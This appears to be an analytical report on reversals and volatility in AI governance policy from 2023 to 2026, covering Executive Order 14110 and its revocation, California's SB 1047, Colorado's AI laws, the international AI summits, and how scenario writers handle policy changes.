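# Policy Reversals and Partisan Swings in Scenarios of AI Governance

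## Three changes of direction in AI policy, 2023 to 2026

A scenario is a structured account of how the future might go. Governments, companies and researchers write scenarios to test their plans against futures they cannot rule out. Scenarios about artificial intelligence (AI) have to address governance, meaning the laws, official orders and promises that constrain the companies building it. Many writers produce end-state scenarios, which describe conditions at a final date, often 2030, without specifying how they come about. Such a scenario might have governments licensing every large AI developer, or it might have almost no rules. What should it say about governance if policy can change direction before 2030?

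Suppose a scenario has American developers reporting their largest training runs to the government in 2030. A president might have imposed that duty in 2023 and nobody ever lifted it. Or a successor might have dropped it in 2025 and a third president brought it back in 2029. The duty in 2030 is the same either way, but a company making plans in 2026 would be subject to it throughout the intervening years in the first case and only from 2029 in the second.

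How easily a policy changes direction depends a good deal on who has the power to undo it. An American president can issue an executive order, a written instruction to federal departments and agencies, without a vote in Congress. The order can draw only on powers that the Constitution or an existing statute gives the president, and any later president can revoke it by signing another. A statute is a law that a legislature has passed, normally with the signature of a president or governor, and undoing it takes another statute or a court ruling. Federal law can also override state law, which is called preemption, so Congress can cancel a California law that California's legislature wants to keep. Voluntary commitments are the easiest to undo, because a company that pledged to test its products or a government that signed a summit declaration can drop the commitment on its own.

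Between 2023 and 2026, AI policy changed direction in each of these settings. The disputes were largely about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and covers workers, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI as well as safety.

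In section 4.2, which covered frontier models, Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to require ongoing reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. Companies had to disclose their current and planned training work, the measures protecting it from theft or sabotage, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

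Dangerous capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, and the order's interim test used computing power instead. Until Commerce defined a better test, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would reach the model threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, though real training runs take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum. Companies only had to report, and section 4.2 did not limit the size of the models they could train or require them to wait for permission.

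Congress had passed no statute that imposed such a duty, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for a companion measure, which directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when foreign customers used their machines to train large models with potential for cyberattacks. In September 2024 Commerce also proposed writing the main duty into federal regulations, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Developers above the threshold would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing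 Clusters* (2024).

By then it was publicly known that the order was likely to be repealed. At a rally in late 2023, within about two months of Biden signing the order, Donald Trump had promised to repeal it (Defense One, 2024). The Republican Party (2024) repeated the promise in its platform of 8 July 2024, which convention delegates adopted a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The platform's two sentences on AI pledge to repeal a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", which the party said imposed radical left-wing ideas, and support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". They do not mention reporting duties, computing thresholds or safety tests.

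Some critics objected to the use of an executive order as much as to its content. In remarks reprinted in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer, a fellow at the free-market think tank, called the platform's language an unsurprising backlash and objected to making AI law "by executive decree". His objection has some merit even if the reporting duty was a good idea, because Biden's successor could undo the order without Congress, just as Biden had issued it.

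Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office and 448 days after Biden had signed it. He did so in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). By his count in a follow-up that March, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), it revoked 78 orders and memoranda. In the preamble Trump criticised diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy, but gave no reason related to AI. Congress had no vote on the revocation and received notice afterwards, in a letter of 17 March, the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), in which Trump cited the emergency-powers statute behind the cloud provision.

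Trump issued a replacement on 23 January. The order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Fortune (2025) pointed out that he did not name the policies that had been holding AI back. He told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Where this would take time, they were to provide exemptions in the meantime. The only documents with their own deadline were two budget-office memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, which the office had 60 days to bring into line with the policy.

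Trump revoked Biden's order in a day, but the work that agencies had built on it came up for review piece by piece, and some of it survived. The revocation left in place the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the order's reporting duty. As long as Congress keeps that statute in force, another president could restore the duty about as quickly as Trump removed it. Trump's own White House changed course on AI in 2026.

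### California's SB 1047

While the federal order was still in force, legislators in California tried to put firmer duties into a statute. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists four sponsors, all Democrats. The legal blog Inside Global Tech noted that the bill drew on concepts from Biden's order. An early version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the order. Legislators later added a cost test, and the law firm Pillsbury described the bill as covering models that cost at least $100 million to train.

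According to the legislature's digest of the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the bill would have required developers, before training a model, to build in the means to shut it down completely and promptly, and to write a safety and security protocol that the state attorney general could read in full. Developers could not have released the model, or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, gives cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction as examples. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general, within 72 hours according to AGORA's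 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), and the attorney general could have taken developers to court.

The bill also included protection for whistleblowers, a duty on operators of computing clusters to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model, and a new Board of Frontier Models to approve updates to the definition of a covered model. Wiener wanted to make companies answerable for what their models did, which went further than Biden's requests for information.

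The bill passed comfortably, though opposition grew along the way. The Senate passed it by 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024, and the Assembly by 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting (FastDemocracy, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). A day later the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9. Support came mainly from Democrats. In June, none of the three Republicans on one Assembly committee voted either way (Open States, *Vote on SB 1047*, 2024).

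Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and for applying the same stringent standards to a large model even when it did something basic. He wanted any framework to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

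TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports Wiener's reply that the governor had criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He had a point, since Newsom's worry about small models suggests a wider law and his worry about basic functions suggests a narrower one. The two worries are consistent if regulators should look at a system's use and demonstrated risk, whatever its size. But that would be a different sort of law from Wiener's bill, which addressed what a very capable model might make possible before anyone knows how people will use it. A rule about uses comes late for that. Gluck records that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, had fought the bill. Newsom did not discuss the companies' lobbying in his message, and we cannot tell from his stated reasons how much it influenced him.

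Newsom was careful not to reject regulation itself. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. On the day of the veto he announced that his administration had enlisted experts to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024); the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was one of them. He also gave federal work as a reason for patience, pointing to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body set up in the wake of Biden's order, which was then preparing guidance on national security risks. But part of that work was open to a change of president. Less than four months after the veto, Trump had revoked the order, and in 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation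 (CAISI).

Overriding the veto required two thirds of the members of each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short of the 54 required, and the veto stood. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a less demanding bill by the same senator, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

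### The AI summits

The third change took place over four international AI summits that governments have held since 2023. Each summit ended in at least one non-binding joint text.

| Place and date | Title | Main text | Who endorsed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, UK, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, with both the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Ten countries and the EU, with the US but without China |
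| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | About 60 signatories, with China and India but without the US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, with the US, the UK and China |

The British government convened the Bletchley meeting on AI safety two days after Biden signed his order. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They agreed to identify the risks they shared and to build policies in proportion to them.

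At the Seoul meeting in May 2024, well before the American election, safety became one of three aims, alongside innovation and inclusion. Yet the meeting also produced the most specific safety promises of the series. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

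The French hosts gave the Paris summit a broader programme, with jobs, energy use, public-interest AI and access for poorer countries. In the joint statement, "safe" is one adjective in a list with open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, secure and trustworthy. Vice-President JD Vance, speaking three weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. He also said that this did not mean dropping all concerns about safety, though accounts of the speech often omit that remark.

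The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the Paris statement, but for different reasons. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on the harder questions of national security, a subject close to the one Britain had chosen for the Bletchley summit.

In New Delhi the Indian government put development first: access to computing power, skills, economic growth and social benefit. Safe and trusted AI was one of seven themes. The United States and the United Kingdom signed this time, making the list of signatories the longest of the series, but safety had a much smaller place than at Bletchley. Across the four meetings, a scenario writer who measured international cooperation by counting signatures would see it recover and grow after Seoul, while one who measured it by the attention governments paid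 to catastrophic risk would see it shrink.

The hosts' priorities explain much of this. Each host government picks the title and drafts the agenda, and it does not have to continue the previous host's work. Switzerland has announced that it will hold the next summit in Geneva in 2027, where it could give safety more or less priority.

These three changes differ in kind. A new president revoked an order that his party had promised to repeal. A governor blocked a bill from his own party, with no change of government before or after. Successive hosts changed the focus of a series of meetings without any government having to withdraw the first declaration. A scenario for 2030 in which policy changes direction only when the White House changes hands would allow for only the first of these.

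## What counts as a policy reversal

A policy reversal is a decision that undoes an earlier policy. Trump's revocation of Biden's reporting duty is a fairly clear example. In less clear cases, someone with authority must have adopted the earlier policy, and the later decision must have a date and must return the duty to where it stood before that policy, or move it further in the same direction.

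When we can count the companies that a duty covers, we can calculate whether the last condition is met. Suppose a law requires 20 companies to report their training runs, when none had to before, and a later amendment cuts the number to 12. The amendment undoes (20 − 12) / (20 − 0) = 40 per cent of the original change, which makes it a dilution. If it undid 100 per cent, it would be a reversal, even if the law was never repealed and just had a threshold too high for any company to meet.

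Political scientists have studied a related idea, policy dismantling, which *Dismantling Public Policy* (Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, 2012) defines as the "cutting, reduction, diminution or complete removal of existing policies". Dismantling is broader than reversal because it includes small cuts, but narrower because it only covers reductions in policy. For example, a president who restores a reporting duty that a predecessor abolished has reversed a policy but has not dismantled one.

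Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill classify policy dismantling by whether politicians take an active decision and whether they want the public to notice. Gravey and Jordan's *Policy dismantling at EU level* describes the four resulting types. In active dismantling, politicians cut policy openly and claim the credit. In symbolic dismantling, they announce cuts they never make. They can also move a policy to another arena, such as a lower level of government, or dismantle it by default, leaving a rule unchanged while changing conditions weaken it. Only active dismantling reliably meets the test for a reversal.

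### Six changes that resemble a reversal

A bill that fails is not a policy reversal, because it leaves the law unchanged. Developers had reason to prepare for SB 1047, so Newsom's veto reversed an expectation, but California had never imposed the duties in the bill. The difference between dropping a proposal and repealing a law also mattered in the European Union in 1992. The British government wanted to cut European environmental law and asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, for a list of measures to drop. Gravey and Jordan recount that the Commission offered 20 proposals for new legislation and no existing laws. The British then drew up their own list of 37 directives and regulations that had already been adopted. Its environmental items included one directive to repeal and five to weaken, so most of these changes would have diluted the law rather than reversed it.

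A delay changes when a duty starts but not the duty itself, as when the EU postponed some duties under its AI Act. But if a legislature suspends a duty without setting a new date, the effect is the same as repeal until someone sets one.

**Dilution** keeps a duty in place but weakens what it requires. When the EU revised its Drinking Water Directive in 1998, it loosened the standards for chloride, nitrites and sodium, but suppliers still had standards to meet.

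**Replacement by a weaker law.** A legislature can repeal one statute and enact a less demanding one in the same bill. Readers can then tell little from the word "repeal" about what has changed, and must compare the two laws duty by duty to find out.

Bauer and Knill classify relabelling a policy as symbolic. The 2025 renaming of the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI is not in itself a reversal, and any claim that the institute's work changed needs separate evidence.

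**Drift** occurs when a rule stays the same but no longer fits changed circumstances. The idea comes largely from Hacker (2004), *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, a study of American social policy since the 1970s. Hacker found that most programmes had resisted cuts but protected people less completely than before, because the risks people faced had changed and the programmes had not adapted.

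AI policy is unusually exposed to drift because its rules often contain technical quantities. Suppose Biden's order had survived with its threshold of 10^26 operations, and that every year better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If training a model took 10^26 operations in 2023, training an equally capable one in 2026 would take 10^26 / 2^3, or 1.25 × 10^25, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Drift can also tighten a rule, since a fixed threshold would cover more companies if they spent more on computing each year.

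*Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) counts drift among the "hidden faces of institutional change". Drift is awkward for a scenario writer because there is no decision to put a date on. Opponents of a rule can still cause drift deliberately by blocking every update.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's law was delayed, became subject to a court order and was replaced in under two years. Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It targeted algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination resulting from the use of an AI system, in decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers of high-risk systems and the "deployers" who use them had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable discrimination. A deployer that ran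 a risk-management programme, assessed the system's impact and reviewed it every year, among other steps, would be presumed to have met this duty unless someone proved otherwise. These duties were to start on 1 February 2026.

The Colorado General Assembly returned to the law in a special session in August 2025. It first considered a bill that would have eliminated the 2024 provisions. The version that Polis signed on 28 August only moved the start date to 30 June 2026 (Plural Policy, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025), the delay was meant to give legislators time to consider substantive amendments in 2026. Under the definition above, this was a delay, although it came out of an attempt at repeal.

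Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both went to court over the law. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 while the litigation continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The bill passed the Senate by 34 to 1 and the House by 57 to 6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026), whereas the House had passed the 2024 Act by 41 to 22. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both laws, called the earlier one "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

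The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as a person's education, job, housing, credit or health care. The table compares its main provisions with those of the 2024 Act. In the last column, −1 means the rule is looser, +1 means it is stricter, and 0 means there is little or no change.

| Duty or right | 2024 Act | 2026 law | Code |
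|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Removed | −1 |
| Risk-management programme, impact assessment, annual review | Deployers | Removed | −1 |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Removed | −1 |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Required | Required | 0 |
| Notice to consumers | Required | Required, with an explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision | 0 |
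| Correction of wrong personal data | Available | Available | 0 |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable, by a trained reviewer with power to overrule the system | Mixed |
| Contract clauses that indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology | No specific rule | Void | +1 |

The removals are those listed in Mondaq, and the rule on contracts comes from Holland & Knight (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets a demanding standard for human reviewers, who must consider the relevant evidence and not simply default to the system's output. But a company can now refuse a review on grounds of cost as well as feasibility.

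Colorado therefore reversed its attempt to make companies prevent discrimination in advance, but kept the consumer's right to know about an automated decision and contest it. A rental applicant rejected by a landlord's software can still ask for a person to review the case. The software's developer no longer has a specific duty to guard against bias beforehand, although discrimination remains illegal under other laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected that the rewrite removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), and the top three rows of the table support that objection.

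A policy can be reversed once somebody with authority has adopted it, even if it never came into force. Morrison Foerster (2026) point out that Colorado's 2024 Act will never take effect, so no company ever had to obey its duty of care, just as no company ever had to obey California's SB 1047. But Colorado had adopted the duty. Without another statute to remove it, the duty would have remained state law with a start date of 30 June 2026, subject to the court's order. SB 1047 was vetoed, so companies in California would have had no duty unless legislators acted again.

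### When only the rhetoric changes

Leaders often announce a change of direction without changing the rules. In *Does the European Union have a reverse gear*, Gravey and Jordan (2016) followed 19 European environmental laws through 47 reforms. Governments or the Commission had openly marked out all 19 for cuts between 1992 and 2014. Sixteen were cut in some way, but across all the reforms, cuts were less common than either expansion or no change. Removals made up 12 per cent of the changes Gravey and Jordan coded in the number of instruments, such as pollution limits or reporting duties. Among the 18 reforms that did not follow an open call for cuts, the figure was 6 per cent.

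So political calls for cuts are some evidence that cuts will follow, but most of these calls did not lead to a reversal. The sample probably overstates how often laws are cut in general, because it includes only laws that somebody wanted to cut.

This approach misses some changes in enforcement. A government can stop applying a law without amending it, for instance by cutting the regulator's budget. Gravey and Jordan left administrative capacity and enforcement out of their coding because both are hard to interpret without detailed local knowledge. A written decision to stop enforcing a duty can count as a reversal because it is a dated act, while a slow decline in inspections is closer to drift.

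### Measuring volatility

Policy volatility is how often and how far policy changes direction over a period, whereas a reversal is a single event. Anyone with a dated record can measure volatility by the number of changes of direction, the average size of a move, and the length of each phase between changes. The table gives invented scores, out of ten, for how much three countries require developers to disclose about their models.

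| Country | Strictness in years 1 to 8 | Average | Changes of direction | Average move | Completed phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 point | None |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2, 2, 8, 8, 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 points | 2 years each |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 5 | 0 | 6 points | None |

All three have the same average strictness. A company in country A can plan for the current rule or a slightly stricter one, while in country B any four-year project will face both regimes. B also starts and ends at 2, so comparing only the first and last years would show no change.

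A general measure of spread is a poor substitute for counting reversals. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, is 3 points for both Country B and Country C, even though C changed its policy once and kept to it while B changed direction three times. Phase length is also useful because it distinguishes three reversals in three years followed by five quiet years from three reversals spread evenly over eight years.

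Writers on AI policy tend to use "reversal" more loosely. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) calls American national policymaking "highly unstable and volatile". It describes three events after the 2024 election, which are the dismantling of Biden's policies, a new programme for sharing federal scientific data, and a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, which Congress rejected. Only the first contains a reversal. The full record may still justify the paper's description, but these events are not enough to show it.

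### Why one scale of strictness misleads

A single strictness score for each government can miss large changes, because AI policy consists of several policies that can move in opposite directions. Suppose a government loosens its rules for developers from 7 to 3 and tightens its controls on chip exports, which restrict foreign access to the processors that train AI models, from 3 to 7. With equal weights, the score stays at 5 despite two large changes. With unequal weights, the apparent direction depends on which policy counts for more. The score falls from 5.8 to 4.2 if developer rules carry 70 per cent of the weight, and rises from 4.2 to 5.8 if export controls do.

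A single scale can also show a reversal where none occurred. If a government tightens its rules for developers one year and relaxes export controls the next, the score rises and then falls, even though the second decision did not undo the first.

Gravey and Jordan avoided this by coding parts of each law separately, with +1 for expansion, −1 for dismantling, 0 for no change and a further category for mixed or unclear cases. Expansion in one part did not cancel a cut in another. When the EU revised its Bathing Water Directive in 2006, for example, it removed 26 instruments and added 10, and a net count would have hidden the additions. Some trackers of AI law also record parts of a law separately. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado General Assembly adopted Bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* (2026) records the consumer rights in Colorado's new law, and Digital Policy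 Alert has a separate entry for the law's design requirements.

Separate coding does not show whether a government has become stricter overall, and it records more changes for a law with many small duties than for a law with a few large ones. Gravey and Jordan had this problem with water rules, which contain long lists of standards. Counting decisions instead of duties mostly solves this problem when the aim is to measure how often policy reverses.

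In this report, an event counts as a reversal if a body with the necessary authority makes a dated decision that returns a named duty, power or restriction to its position before an earlier adopted policy, or moves it past that position. The change can make rules stricter or looser. A single decision that removes several duties counts as one reversal. Failed bills, postponements to a fixed date, name changes, speeches and policy drift do not count. When a decision removes some duties and keeps others, only the removed duties count as reversed. For example, Colorado reversed its duty of care in May 2026 but not its rules on notice to consumers.

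## The assumption that governance moves in one direction

The monotonic assumption is that governance only gets stronger or only gets weaker over time. The term comes from mathematics, where a monotonic sequence can level off but never reverses direction. In the earlier table of invented disclosure rules, countries A and C fit the assumption, but country B does not. A scenario based on it can include delays and pauses but no reversals. Writers can make this assumption without noticing when they choose a level of regulation for 2030 and suppose that policy moves only toward it.

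### The case for steady strengthening

The case for expecting rules to tighten steadily has four steps:

1. As AI systems become more capable, the harm they do becomes easier to see.
2. Visible harm leads people to demand rules.
3. Governments meet the demand.
4. The rules last once governments have made them.

Suppose steps 1 to 3 each have an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the steps before them hold. All three then hold about 51 per cent of the time (0.8^3), so about half of the advances in AI bring no new rules. This makes policy tighten unevenly, but policy reverses only if step 4 fails.

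More capable AI systems can do more damage, but how much of it people see also depends on who uses the systems. In one scenario from the British Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), AI systems are only moderately capable, but so many people can run them that the authorities struggle with fraud and identity theft. Dangers from frontier models may stay hidden for longer, because companies test their newest models in private.

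Even when people see a problem, their interest tends to fade. The economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an essay on environmental politics. A problem exists before the public notices it. Then an alarming event brings a rush of concern and confidence in a quick solution. People gradually realise what the solution would cost, many of them grow discouraged or bored, and another problem takes its place. On this account, demand for rules comes in bursts. Downs also thought that agencies and programmes created during a burst often outlast it, so old rules usually remain when attention fades, though few new ones are added.

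Governments do not always meet the demand, either. California's legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it. The economic historian Robert Higgs gives a much larger example in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), his history of the federal government's growth. President Grover Cleveland's administration resisted calls for federal intervention in the depression of the 1890s, whereas later presidents greatly expanded the government during two world wars and the Great Depression. Higgs attributed the difference largely to a change in ideology, as leaders and voters had come to expect the government to act by the time of the later crises.

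Higgs's better-known finding, about what happens after a crisis, is the best support for the claim that rules last. Federal power grew quickly in each emergency and shrank afterwards, but it remained greater than it would have been without the emergency. He called this a ratchet. For example, the federal government took over the railways in 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920, but Congress left the commission that regulated them with wider powers than it had before the war.

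In a ratchet of this kind, government control rises and then partly falls. Suppose the strictness of a country's rules goes from 2 to 8 in a crisis and then settles at 4. The retreat undoes four of the six points gained, or 67 per cent. The rules as a whole have been diluted, but some of the emergency measures may have ended completely, as federal control of the railways did. Someone writing about the whole twentieth century could reasonably draw a rising line through these episodes, but a scenario that ends in 2030 might cover only the expansion or only the retreat. Higgs was writing about wars and depressions, and we do not know whether an AI accident would have a similar effect.

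Voters themselves can turn against more regulation. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared them to a thermostat in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). In his model, the demand for more or less of a policy is the gap between the level people want and the level they have:

R = P* − P

Here R is the demand for change, P* is the level people want and P is the current level. If people want a strictness of 6 and the current level is 4, R is +2 and they ask for more. If the government then raises it to 8, R is −2 and they ask for less, although they still want 6. Wlezien found this pattern in American public opinion, where support for more spending on defence and social programmes tended to fall after spending had risen.

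The thermostat model does not make reversals inevitable. If advances in AI raised the level people want from 6 to 7 and then to 8, a government could follow one step behind without ever reversing. The model also depends on people noticing what the government has done, and few voters are likely to have noticed a reporting duty that applied to a handful of companies. Trump's promise to repeal Biden's order also came too soon for the public to have reacted to the order's effects. Political scientists who study repeal have found that a rule's survival depends on more than public demand. Still, the objections to assuming steady strengthening are enough to make it doubtful over a period as short as five or six years.

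### The case for steady weakening

The opposite argument, that rules only loosen, rests on competition. Advanced AI could bring wealth and military power, and safety rules take time and money to follow. A country or company that keeps its rules while a rival drops them may fall behind, so it drops them too. Afterwards, nobody wants to be the first to bring them back. Vance made part of this argument in his Paris speech.

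In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe running 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams compete to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Company teams often stressed safety to governments while giving it little priority themselves. In almost all of the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one party broke the agreement. The players had no money or lives at stake, though, which may have made them more willing to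 take risks.

Competition in the same games also drew governments further into the industry. Late in the game, Chinese teams often nationalised companies, and American teams tended to form public-private partnerships with them. Safety got less attention while state control increased. Real governments have also added rules because of competition. GO-Science cites American limits on investment in Chinese AI and advanced chips, which the US government justified on national security grounds.

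Competition has also not stopped every government from adding safety rules. California, home to several of the leading developers, enacted SB 53 eight months after Trump revoked Biden's order.

If harm pushes governments to tighten their rules and competition pushes them to loosen them, policy will move in one direction only if the same pressure is always stronger. A serious accident might increase demand for rules for a year or two, and then a rival country's breakthrough might increase demand to drop them.

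### The UK's 2023 scenarios

GO-Science drew up its scenarios to inform the Bletchley summit of November 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. Its staff chose five "critical uncertainties": AI's capability, who owns it and can access it, its safety, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context. They gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, making 32 combinations. Discarding the implausible or incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five scenarios.

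Regulation appears in only one of the scales for these uncertainties, the one for global cooperation, where countries' regulations align at one end and diverge at the other. The table scores each story's capability and cooperation from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and summarizes how cooperation develops.

| Scenario | Capability | Cooperation | How cooperation develops by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | Gets worse as AI breakthroughs lead to incidents and conflicts between blocs |
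| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | Stays limited because countries are racing each other |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | Stays weak as governments deal with crime and espionage |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 2 | Makes some progress on safety, then slows over how to handle the newest systems |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | Improves late in the decade as climate change worsens and AI does some harm |

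No government in these stories adopts an AI rule and later repeals it. The closest example is a passing remark in AI Disrupts the Workforce that other countries change their regulations and heavily regulated British industries ask for the same. GO-Science also lists 15 turning points in 2025 that lead to the five scenarios. They include a chip shortage, a medical breakthrough and a collapse in AI investment, but no election or change in AI law. Its discussion of misuse does mention elections, but as something people might use AI to interfere with.

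The cooperation score is also highest in the scenario where AI is least capable, contrary to the idea that more capable AI brings stronger governance. The experts thought it plausible that highly capable systems would set off an arms race, which is closer to the argument that governance would weaken. The five scenarios were chosen for their variety, so they are not evidence about the world, but they show that GO-Science was not assuming steady progress towards stricter rules.

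The original uncertainties did not cover regulation. When GO-Science presented the scenarios to 32 members of the public, it widened the uncertainty about ownership and access to include laws and regulations so that participants could discuss them. The participants agreed that safety was the highest priority and saw constraints on AI as a way to achieve it.

GO-Science left new British policy out of its scenarios, an approach it calls "policy off", so that officials could use them to test policies. An official can add a licensing scheme to each scenario, for example, and work out what changes. If the scenarios already included licensing, the official could not tell what the new scheme had added. GO-Science did expect British policy to change, and called it "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030.

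This is a good reason to leave out British policy, but not American policy. British ministers cannot choose American policy and have to plan around it, as they do with the supply of chips. Suppose that in 2024 a British department had a plan that relied on American developers reporting their training runs to Washington. Nothing in the five scenarios would have prompted officials to ask what would happen if that requirement ended, as it did in January 2025.

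GO-Science notes one such change in its own evidence: the United States left the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2020 and rejoined in 2021. It also asks how cooperation on climate might affect cooperation on AI. It had less evidence of such changes in AI policy itself. GO-Science collected the evidence for a companion paper, which already contained scenarios to 2030, between April and September 2023, before Biden signed the order that Trump would revoke. The full set came out in April 2025, three months after the revocation.

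The 2023 scenarios hold British policy fixed and omit changes in American AI policy. International cooperation varies between scenarios, but within each one it stays weak or moves mainly in one direction.

### Elections and fading attention in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players can reverse almost any policy, because they make up their own policy actions and the facilitator decides what follows. Each team gets two such actions per turn, which represents two years. The United States holds a presidential election every second turn, and the facilitator decides the result by rolling dice and weighing circumstances such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. When the presidency changed parties, the American team often broke with its previous strategy on the next turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to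 a Republican president was usually very disruptive to trust and international agreements.

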